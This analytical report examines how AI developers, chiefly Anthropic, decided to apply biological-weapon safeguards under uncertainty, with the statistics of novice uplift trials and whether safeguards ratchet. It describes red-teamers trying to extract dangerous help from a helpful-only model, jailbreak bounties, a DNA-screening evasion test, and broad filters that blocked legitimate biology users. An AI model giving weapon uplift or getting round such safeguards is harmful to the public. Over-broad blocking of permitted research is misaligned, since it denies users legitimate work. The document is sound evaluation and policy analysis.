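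The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein adopts, distinguishes versions of the precautionary principle partly by what they require. One version requires the best available protective technology for an activity of uncertain danger unless the activity's supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. Another prohibits the activity until they can show this. Anthropic's policy resembles the first version, because the company could release Opus 4 as long as the safeguards were in place. Critics who treat every precaution as a ban therefore overlook much of the case for ASL-3.

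Sunstein also suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence controls. An AI company could likewise start with more testing and monitoring, add a narrow filter when the danger becomes credible, and restrict a model more severely only if the evidence gets stronger or the stakes rise.

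### When "cannot rule out" is a good enough reason

A company can defend safeguards on this ground if it meets six conditions:

1. **It has evidence that makes the danger credible.** A missing test is not enough, because a company cannot rule out much about a model it has not tested. Opus 4 met this condition, given its planning-trial result and the red-teamers' concerns.
2. **It says how probable is too probable.** A rough range would do. A wide range of estimates can justify a cheap filter, so the exact figure matters less there than it does for a costly restriction. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave one.
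3. **It chooses the narrowest precaution that does most of the work.** The harm that the precaution might cause must not be serious and credible enough to trigger the same rule. Anthropic's filters probably met this condition when they covered only the worst biological weapons.
4. **It has reason to think the safeguards will avert a worthwhile share of the loss.** The estimate has to allow for jailbreaks, theft and attackers who switch to another model.
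5. **It treats similar models alike.** The European Commission's guidance on the precautionary principle, as Sunstein reports, asks for measures that are consistent with earlier ones. OpenAI's different treatment of o3 and ChatGPT agent needed a better explanation than it gave.
6. **It decides in advance what would make it remove the safeguards.** Kaplan's remark that Anthropic could return to ASL-2 meets only part of this condition. The company also needs a date for looking again and a result that would change its mind.

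## Whether more evidence can settle the question

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote that the possibility of AI helping individuals to make and use such weapons "remains uncertain and not yet empirically established". It then helped fund the largest public laboratory trial of AI assistance for novices. In February 2026, after seeing the results, Anthropic still called the evidence ambiguous. The trial was too small to settle the question, but even a larger one would have left some doubt.

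### Easy tests only help while models fail them

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model could coach a novice through making a weapon, and it gives the model a biology exam. A model with that ability would pass 99% of the time, but one without it would still pass 80% of the time, because answering questions is easier than coaching. A fail would therefore lower the company's estimate from 30% to about 2%, while a pass would raise it only to about 35%.

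More exams of the same kind add little evidence, because a model that passes one usually passes the others. Even so, Epoch AI found that automatically graded questions made up about half of OpenAI's biological tests and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

No company could ethically ask novices to make a real weapon, so tests have to use harmless substitutes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all the company's models as of February, lists this as one of three reasons for its "significant uncertainty". The other two are that Anthropic does not know how skilled an attacker would be and that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. A laboratory trial can measure hands-on skill, which written exercises miss, but no trial can show who will attempt an attack.

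### What ruling uplift out demands

Most trials test whether people with a model do better than people without one by more than chance would explain. A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that the model doesn't help, because a small trial may miss a real effect. To rule uplift out, researchers have to choose in advance the smallest uplift that would matter, called the margin. They then have to show that the upper confidence limit on the uplift, the highest value reasonably consistent with their data, is below that margin.

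Take a task that 5% of novices complete unaided, and suppose the margin is a doubling, to 10%. The researchers accept a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out a doubling. If the model in fact makes no difference, they want an 80% chance of showing that it does not double the rate. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates is about

√(2 × 0.95 / (0.05 × *n*)) = √(38/*n*)

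On this scale, a doubling is ln 2, or 0.693, away from no effect. That distance must be at least 2.487 standard errors, which is 1.645 for the 5% risk plus 0.842 for the 80% chance. Solving 0.693 = 2.487 × √(38/*n*) gives about 490 people per group.

The trial needs many more people if the model helps a little or if success is rare. Ruling out a doubling takes about 1,700 people per group if the true uplift is 1.42, and about 26,000 if the model makes no difference but only one novice in 1,000 succeeds unaided. Choosing a margin in percentage points can make the trial smaller. Ruling out a rise of 5 points from the 5% starting rate takes about 235 people per group, because the margin no longer depends on an uncertain control rate.

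Even a large trial can be inconclusive. The table shows four possible results of a trial with 500 people in each group, assuming 25 people in the group without the model succeed.

| Successes with the model | Uplift | 90% range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (5%) | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 | A doubling is ruled out |
| 35 (7%) | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.1 | No significant difference, but a doubling is still possible |
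| 40 (8%) | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.4 | The model helps, but perhaps by less than a doubling |
| 75 (15%) | 3.0 | 2.1 to 4.3 | The model at least doubles success |

Each end of a 90% range corresponds to a one-sided 5% test. The second result is the easiest to misread, because "Trial finds no significant uplift" would be an accurate headline.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices a fully equipped laboratory and told them what to achieve but not how. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions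 over eight weeks, with unlimited attempts at each task.

The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials that did not combine into anything dangerous. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The team registered this measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team lowered the standard for successful virus production after the study, but before learning who had been in which group.

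People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The trial covered several of the models whose status was in doubt, but it tested them as a set, so a clear benefit would not have shown which model was responsible.

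| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the core tasks with the internet alone and four with AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

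The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The team had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have required about 75 people per group. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. At the control group's rate of 6.6%, ruling out a doubling of the success rate would take about 365 people per group, nearly five times as many as took part.

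Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that AI raises success 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the range is 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect, but adds that a precise estimate would need a larger sample.

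The upper end of the trial's main interval, 2.62, is just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8-fold uplift, which it originally derived for a "real-world" trial. This is a fragile basis for clearing the models, because a common alternative formula puts the upper end at 2.83, and it would have been around 3 if one more person in the AI group had finished. Anthropic did not mention the limit when it called the evidence ambiguous.

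### How each side reads it

People who think the danger is overstated can point to the problems AI users had. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Between weeks 2 and 8, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

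However, the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the four main tasks, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% of AI users completed the cell task, compared with 63% of the others. That difference is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the cell task was one of several and the team did not correct for multiple tests. The comparison also leaves out people who dropped out.

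The trial may also understate what a determined person could get from AI. Participants had four hours of training on the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, because an attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate steps together.

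Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow human cells, which the trial team had expected to be hard without a mentor. But most people in both groups failed the later tasks, so the difficulty of lab work does seem to offer some protection, at least over eight weeks.

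Suppose a company thought there was a 30% chance that these models doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, and a 70% chance that they made no difference. A trial with 36% power would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, so a non-significant result should lower the 30% only to about 22%. Slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, and using the actual counts lowers the estimate to roughly 15%. The trial is evidence of safety, but not enough for a company that wanted the chance below 5%.

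Forecasters were similarly cautious in responding to the results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty did not change their estimate, and nine raised it.

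They also considered a future trial in which 5% succeeded without AI and 25% with it. That result would raise the median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. In their view, even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the risk, because much else has to happen before an outbreak.

### Trials take longer than models last

The trial's last session was in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. By then Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. A team of four had spent more than a year preparing and running it.

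Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, so a trial with 490 people per group would cost about $12 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants. It would probably cost less, since some costs are fixed, and a leading AI company could afford it. Righetti thinks finding people who can run such a trial is harder than paying for it. More money also wouldn't make an eight-week trial fit between the end of a model's training and its release, which may be only days or weeks apart.

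Righetti proposes running quick tests on every new model and laboratory trials about twice a year, to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory. Between trials, a company might release a model that turns out to need stronger safeguards. The plan therefore works only if the risk during that time is tolerable and the company can add safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

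As of September 2026, the 153-person trial was still the main laboratory evidence cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The review also describes a 2026 study of biology tasks done entirely on computers, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. These findings are compatible, since AI may help much more with analysis on a screen than with work at a bench. But they make it harder to summarise uplift in one number, because how much AI helps an attacker depends on which part of the work would otherwise stop them.

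### Two later trials of written plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reverses the burden of proof. The study, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defines in advance who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are serious enough to count, and how to decide whether a model helps. Participants in the biology part needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field.

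One group planned an attack with ordinary internet search, and another with the model. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and improved it with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers could therefore measure separately how much the model helped people start a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

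The model counted as providing material uplift only if it made plans significantly better. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this only for radiological weapons, although experts sometimes rated the instructions in other areas as equal to an expert's. Fixing the criteria beforehand is an improvement because nobody can then adjust them to fit the result. But requiring statistical significance gives a company a reason to prefer small trials, which are less likely to find an effect. Requiring the company to rule out uplift gives it a reason to prefer large trials, because a small one can almost never do that. On the main measure of the 2025 laboratory trial, uplift would count as unconfirmed under Amazon's rule, but the result would be inconclusive under a rule that required ruling out a doubling.

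The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, draws a strong conclusion from a small trial. Reflection gave ten novices an early version of its Beam model and ten others Kimi K3, a competing model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Reflection wrote that, because of the small sample and an extreme outlier, it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

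A small sample and an outlier make the result less certain, but they are not evidence that there is no uplift. Every participant used either Beam or Kimi K3. Without a group that used only the internet, the trial could compare the two models but could not measure how much either helped. If all the plans were very poor, their quality would be some evidence of safety, but the comparison between models would not. Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not test laboratory skill, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

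### Outside review of the same evidence

Companies can also let outsiders check how they interpret the evidence they already have. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports, with few or no redactions, in certain circumstances. Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require such a review, but it was already running pilots.

SecureBio has since published a review of one of these reports. It describes how an outside assessor with access to the unpublished data, and answers to follow-up questions, could reach public conclusions about the risk. Outsiders would then have to rely less on a company's account of its private tests. Such an assessor might also catch a badly chosen margin or a conclusion that the data do not support. But seeing every score from a trial with nine people per group would not make the sample any larger. SecureBio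 also helped to design some of the tests that Anthropic uses, so another reviewer would be better placed to judge whether those tests measure the right thing.

### Did any company say what would change its mind?

Before the 2025 trial ended, a company could have announced how it would respond to each possible result. For example, it could have promised to reconsider the safeguards on the tested models if the trial ruled out a doubling of success, and to declare the threshold crossed if the trial showed at least a doubling. If the result fell in between, it could have promised to keep the safeguards and set a date for the next trial.

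No company appears to have made such a promise. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that the pending results would be "important to informing our assessment of risk", but it did not name a result that would change its decision. OpenAI also did not specify what laboratory findings would change its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Righetti argues that companies should think about which results would trigger safeguards before a trial produces them.

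Anthropic published limits for its planning trial in advance, but it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 despite a score below the lower limit. A score below that limit was therefore not enough to clear a model, and Anthropic never specified how low a score would have to be.

The forecasters came closer to a commitment than the companies did, because they recorded in advance how different results would change their estimates of the risk. A company could likewise record how different trial results would change its estimate of the chance that a model is above the threshold. If no plausible result would change that estimate enough to alter its safeguards, the company would know that the trial could not settle its decision.

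A favourable result would also have had limited practical value by the time it arrived. It could have justified lifting ASL-3 from Claude Opus 4, but not from newer, more capable models that nobody had tested the same way. Since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has applied ASL-3 to any model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it judges from automated tests. It reserves its more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the result might still determine whether ASL-2 or ASL-3 applies. Anthropic therefore did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, and it could conclude only that its ASL-3 models "potentially" meet the novice threshold.

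## Why the safeguards stay and spread

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to one model and called the step provisional. By early October 2026 it had released 16 more models, counting each pair built on the same underlying model as one. All but one had ASL-3 protections or an equivalent, although Anthropic had published no trial showing that any of them could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

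One explanation is a ratchet, a tendency for companies to add safeguards under uncertainty and then not remove them. Four mechanisms could produce one:

- No available test can show that a capable model is safe enough to go without safeguards.
- A new model gets the safeguards because it is at least as capable as an older model that has them.
- Once the safeguards are on, the company stops investigating whether the model needs them.
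- People would blame a company that removed a safeguard before an attack, but would hardly notice one that kept an unnecessary safeguard.

The other explanation is that the models kept getting better. If each model was more capable than the last, a company that judged every one correctly would also end up protecting many in a row.

### Anthropic never settled the question about Opus 4

When Anthropic raised the possibility of removing ASL-3 from Claude Opus 4, it promised to keep evaluating the model. It does not appear to have published a conclusion. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was still uncertain how much risk Opus 4 posed.

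By October 2026, the Transparency Hub, Anthropic's web page summarising its safety testing, listed Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, as retired (Anthropic, 2026). The entry for Opus 4 still gave the May 2025 verdict, and the provisional measure had lasted as long as the model did. This could easily happen again, because Anthropic retired Opus 4 within 17 months of its release, and the one large laboratory trial of novices took more than a year to prepare and run.

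### How the wording changed

In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that its filters covered only the Opus 4 family. Later that month it extended them to the Sonnet line, which it had judged in May not to need them. The table shows how Anthropic described the novice threshold for its main models after that.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Could not clearly rule it out; ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" |
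| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Ruled out the need for ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Same standard as Opus 4.6, which did at least as well on automated tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Protections against CB-1 risks "equal to or stronger than" ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Deployed "under CB-1 capabilities" |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | "difficult to say with full confidence"; treated as CB-1 |
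| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | "We think it is capable" of significantly helping people with basic training |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | More capable than models "conservatively treated" as CB-1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Treated as CB-1 after automated tests only |

Part of the change came from a new policy that Anthropic put into effect on 24 February 2026. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards and CB-1 is a level of ability, so "deployed under CB-1 capabilities" sounds like a finding about the model, whereas "deployed under ASL-3" describes what Anthropic did.

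The statement about Sonnet 5 is the strongest, because Anthropic wrote in June that it thought the model had the dangerous ability. In July it released Opus 5, which is more capable, and wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passed the threshold. If Anthropic was unsure about every model in July, it had no firm finding about Sonnet 5 in June, so the wording for Opus 5 is the better guide to what it knew.

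### Tests can clear weak models but not strong ones

Anthropic did clear one model after Opus 4, the small and fast Haiku 4.5. It did worse than Sonnet 4 in most areas of testing, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. The decision was not obvious, because Haiku 4.5 scored 76% on one of the long virology tasks, closer to Opus 4's 83% than to Sonnet 4's 55%, according to the Anthropic Risk Report.

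Test results no longer exempt stronger models from the safeguards. In the July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic calls a score above 80% on the long virology tasks notable, but no longer names a score that would clear the model. Opus 5 scored 80.2% and 87.2%.

A reassuring result might not help either. On a test of getting past DNA suppliers' safety screening, Opus 5 succeeded for 7 of 10 targets, below the 10 at which Anthropic's lowest level of concern starts. But Anthropic is not confident that differences on this test reflect differences in the real world, so the result did little to show that the model was safe.

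The policy also now includes a promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and it no longer describes how a protected model could return to ASL-2.

### A new model inherits the verdict

Anthropic's rule that any model as capable as Opus 4 needs ASL-3 rests on sound but limited reasoning. If there is a 10% chance that Opus 4 was above the threshold, and a new model is at least as good at everything relevant, then there is at least a 10% chance that the new model is above it too. The safeguards that made sense for Opus 4 therefore make sense for the new model.

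This argument extends uncertainty about one model to later models, but it cannot establish that any of them has the ability. Opus 5 inherited its status from Sonnet 4.6 and similar models, which Anthropic had only "conservatively treated" as having the ability. However many models are added, the argument still depends on one whose status nobody knows. If new evidence had lowered the chance that Opus 4 had the ability from 10% to 1%, every later model that relied on the comparison would have needed its own evidence.

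On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic explains its decision to apply ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.6 by noting that the model performed at or below the level of Opus 4.6, which also had ASL-3. This comparison can show that ASL-3 is enough for Sonnet 4.6, but not that the model needs it. The relevant comparison for that is with Opus 4, the weakest model that Anthropic had been unable to clear.

General capability is also only a rough guide to biological capability. A model could get much better at programming but barely better at helping a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic's comparisons include some biology tests, which reduces this problem, but most of those tests measure the model working alone.

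### Once the safeguards are on, the question gets less attention

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary mitigations are already in place. The question is then "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk". A month later, Anthropic called it "less consequential" in the Opus 5 system card.

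Testing has shifted in the same way. The contents of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published four months after the Opus 4 decision, list six kinds of biological test but no trial with novices like the one for Opus 4. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests, explaining that more expensive studies are unlikely to change the risk assessment for models that do not advance the frontier.

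Haiku 5.5 is the most telling case. Anthropic had reserved its trials with people for models below the frontier, as Haiku 5.5 was, and had cleared its predecessor. But in October, Anthropic said it had skipped the trial and used only automated tests because Haiku 5.5 was "not at the frontier".

The decision may still have been correct, because Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or outscored Sonnet 5 on four automated tests. Under Anthropic's rule about similar capabilities, that was enough for ASL-3.

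Anthropic's defence is that a test is worth little if it cannot change what the company does. That is true, but a novice trial could change what Anthropic does unless the company has already decided to keep the safeguards whatever the result.

The question also matters wherever the filters are not running. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms contractors use to give feedback on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The danger from those exchanges depended much more on what the models could do without filters.

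Anthropic did continue some investigation. It helped pay for the 153-person laboratory trial, which addressed the novice question directly. It also ran expert red-teaming and trials with people on Mythos 5, but the trials involved biologists and chemists with doctorates and mainly concerned the next threshold. Anthropic seems to have moved its most expensive testing to that threshold, where the decision was still open.

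### Removing a safeguard is riskier for the company than keeping it

If a company removes a model's filters and someone later uses that model in an attack, journalists, courts and the public will have a specific decision to examine. If the company keeps filters that nobody needs, thousands of users each lose a little time, and most of them will never know whether the filters were necessary. The person who approves the removal therefore takes a personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to others.

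This mechanism has less direct evidence than the others, because a company is unlikely to write that it kept a safeguard to avoid blame. But the reaction to missing safeguards fits it. The Next Web judged the contractor gap the most serious thing in Anthropic's report, ahead of a higher estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. Earlier, outside critics had attacked Anthropic and OpenAI for leaving the stronger safeguards off Sonnet 4 and o3.

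But companies also face criticism for being too strict. Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5's much broader filters had frustrated legitimate biology users, and announced a change that cut the filters' interventions by about 85%. Criticism can push a company to loosen a safeguard when many customers can plainly see its drawbacks. The novice-level filters are narrower, so fewer people have a reason to complain.

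### Ratchet or rising capability?

If Anthropic were only responding to better models, the protected models should score higher than the unprotected ones, and they mostly do. Opus 4.6 scored 91.2% on the second of the long virology tasks, up from 72% for Opus 4. It also outscored people on all four sets of laboratory biology questions, while Opus 4 did so on three. On SecureBio's virology questions with images, the best score of any ASL-2 model in the February 2026 Risk Report was 39.7%. Sonnet 5 later scored 45% and Opus 5 scored 59%.

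Anthropic also raised its own estimate of the catastrophic risk in this category, from very low but not negligible in April 2026 to low but not negligible in June, although the safeguards were still in place.

If this explanation is right, weaker models should also go without the safeguards, and for a while they did. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 without ASL-3 and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Haiku 5.5 got the safeguards a year after Haiku 4.5, but its test scores suggest it had caught up with larger models. So the safeguards have spread mostly as they would at a careful company.

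Whether the safeguards would ever be removed is much harder to judge. As long as each new model is more capable than the last, a company with a ratchet acts the same as one responding correctly to rising capability. If the evidence about a particular model became more reassuring, the company without a ratchet would narrow or remove that model's safeguards, while the company with one would keep them. The laboratory trial's results in February 2026 were mildly reassuring about several mid-2025 models but far too weak to clear them, so keeping the safeguards was reasonable with or without a ratchet.

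Anthropic could run a fairer test on a model like Haiku 5.5. It would choose in advance a result that would justify ASL-2, give novices a version without filters, and publish what it did afterwards. If no result would be enough to justify ASL-2, that would be strong evidence of a ratchet.

A safeguard is also easier to justify if people are trying to get past it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This supports keeping some protection, but an attempt at misuse does not show that the model would have helped the person succeed.

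### Exemptions and other loosening

Anthropic planned from the start to let some users work without the filters, according to its May 2025 report on the safeguards. By February 2026, it had agreed to as many as 10,000 exemptions at one large life sciences company, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Separately, it was willing to serve models without the filters, on isolated networks, to as many US government users with Secret or Top Secret clearances as it could support.

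It expected to grant more exemptions over time. In 2026 it introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. It also tightened the process in some ways. Since November 2025, large organisations have had to get exemptions for the individual employees who need them, rather than one for the whole organisation.

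By February 2026 Anthropic had also "de-emphasized" one part of the original safeguards, the slower monitoring of past traffic, because the results were not useful enough to act on. It had repeatedly changed the real-time filters, partly to reduce their cost.

These changes rule out the strictest ratchet, in which every safeguard stays exactly as it is. But Anthropic made them because it trusted certain users or found that a measure worked poorly. In May 2025 it said it might remove the novice-level safeguards if it concluded that a model was less dangerous than it had feared, but it has not loosened them for that reason in any published case.

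### What the novice-level filters cost

At launch, Anthropic said its early tests suggested that the filters would add "moderate compute overhead", meaning extra processing for each request, and warned that they might occasionally block legitimate questions. It did not say how often, so outsiders cannot work out how many biologists this affects or compare the burden with the expected benefit.

The exemptions give a rough idea of who bears the burden. A company that negotiates exemptions for up to 10,000 people probably does so because the filters sometimes block their work. For general users, the burden is probably much smaller. When Fable 5's broader filters block a question about virology or toxicology, the system passes it to Opus 5, which has only the novice-level filters. Anthropic evidently expects Opus 5 to answer many such questions.

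The safeguards also cost money to run. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 outside hackers a month have taken part in the programme. It also pays firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. As of February 2026, it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since the filters launched, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that testers reported privately.

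Much of this spending does not grow with the number of protected models. Suppose building and running safeguards from scratch costs $40 million a year, but extending existing ones to another model costs $4 million. In the earlier example, the probability of danger needed to justify them then falls from 5% to 0.5%. A company with working filters should therefore use them on some models that it would not have built them for. This is another reason for safeguards to spread, even if companies make no mistakes and do not fear blame.

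The burden on users does not shrink in the same way. While Haiku 4.5 was the newest small Claude model, biologists could try it when the filters on a larger model blocked their questions, because it had no such filters. Haiku 5.5 does have them, so a student or small laboratory without an exemption has fewer alternatives.

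## The next threshold: novel weapons and the 2026 Claude models

The novice threshold, which Anthropic now calls CB-1, covers existing chemical and biological weapons, while a second threshold in its 2026 policy, CB-2, covers novel ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing a novel weapon. A well-funded team could then use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting a leading specialist.

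On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is public and has extra filters. Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters and is open only to vetted partners. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but still added new biology filters to Fable 5.

### Opposite verdicts from similar doubt

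The table compares the two verdicts in Anthropic's system card.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training | A well-resourced team |
| Kind of weapon | Known | Novel |
| Anthropic's doubt | "difficult to say with full confidence" | "much less clear" than for earlier models |
| Verdict | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Safeguards | ASL-3, including narrow weapons filters | Broad biology and chemistry filters on Fable 5 |

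Anthropic would have classified Mythos 5 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold by default, "without compelling evidence to the contrary". It had no such default for CB-2 and instead weighed the evidence for and against. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, although it thought the model was near the border and might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

Anthropic seems to have required stronger proof that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 than that it had reached CB-1. Suppose it put the chance at 40% for CB-1 and 20% for CB-2. A company that treats a threshold as crossed whenever the chance is above 5% would have treated both as crossed. Applying such a standard to both thresholds would give opposite verdicts only if the chance for CB-2 was very low, which is hard to square with "near the border". Anthropic's 2025 policy counted a model as below a threshold only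 if it was sufficiently far below, and a borderline model could hardly have qualified.

### What the human testers found

Anthropic had two panels of specialists, one its own and one from Deloitte, try to get dangerous help from a helpful-only version of the model. The specialists described the model as a force multiplier for the speed and breadth of expert research. Two biologists rated it as good as a knowledgeable specialist or better. Chemists rated it at or near specialist level, and occasionally close to world-leading. But reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise or withdraw over-optimistic plans, and it recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. Deloitte's testers noticed that it often detected a scientific flaw in a request but carried on with it anyway.

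In a second test, five teams of three developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but Anthropic stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in all of them. Anthropic mentions no comparison group for this trial, so the reported uplift is the participants' own impression. A parallel chemistry trial compared seven chemists with PhDs who used the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic found significant uplift, but the control group was very small.

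The strongest evidence pointing towards CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on this fungus or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

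Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to show that with much confidence. If specialists had no advantage, generalists would take both of the top two places 20% of the time (3/6 × 2/5). If each specialist team were instead twice as likely as each generalist team to take first place, and twice as likely to take second place among the remaining teams, generalists would take both places about 8% of the time (3/9 × 2/8). The result is therefore only 2.4 times as likely with no specialist advantage as with this moderate one.

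Every team also used the model, so the exercise could not show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5. The teams had the equivalent of two working days, which implies a speedup of about 36-fold. The graders were guessing, since nobody did the work without AI, but even if their estimates were five times too high, the speedup would still be about sevenfold.

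### Two design tasks with unpublished data

Anthropic also ran two automated tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The tests used unpublished data, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

The first test used RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The model received RNA sequences with a score for each, but no explanation of what the scores measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. These people had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of computing time.

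Anthropic set two marks in advance: an average score above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and an average above the best participant's score. Over eight attempts, Mythos 5's average passed the first mark on both prediction and design, and also passed the 90th percentile on prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in this job market, which is somewhat generous because the model beat the best participant in one of its eight design attempts but not on average.

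For the second test, the model had to predict whether 1,000 altered versions of a virus shell would assemble properly. The virus is harmless, and gene therapies use it to carry DNA into cells. Anthropic set the passing mark at the score of ESM-2, a specialised AI model trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5 beat that score by reasoning alone, but so had every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onwards, so the result did little to distinguish it from earlier models. Anthropic was more impressed by a variation in which it supplied training data from a different type of the virus. Earlier models did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5's performance held steady. Anthropic read this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

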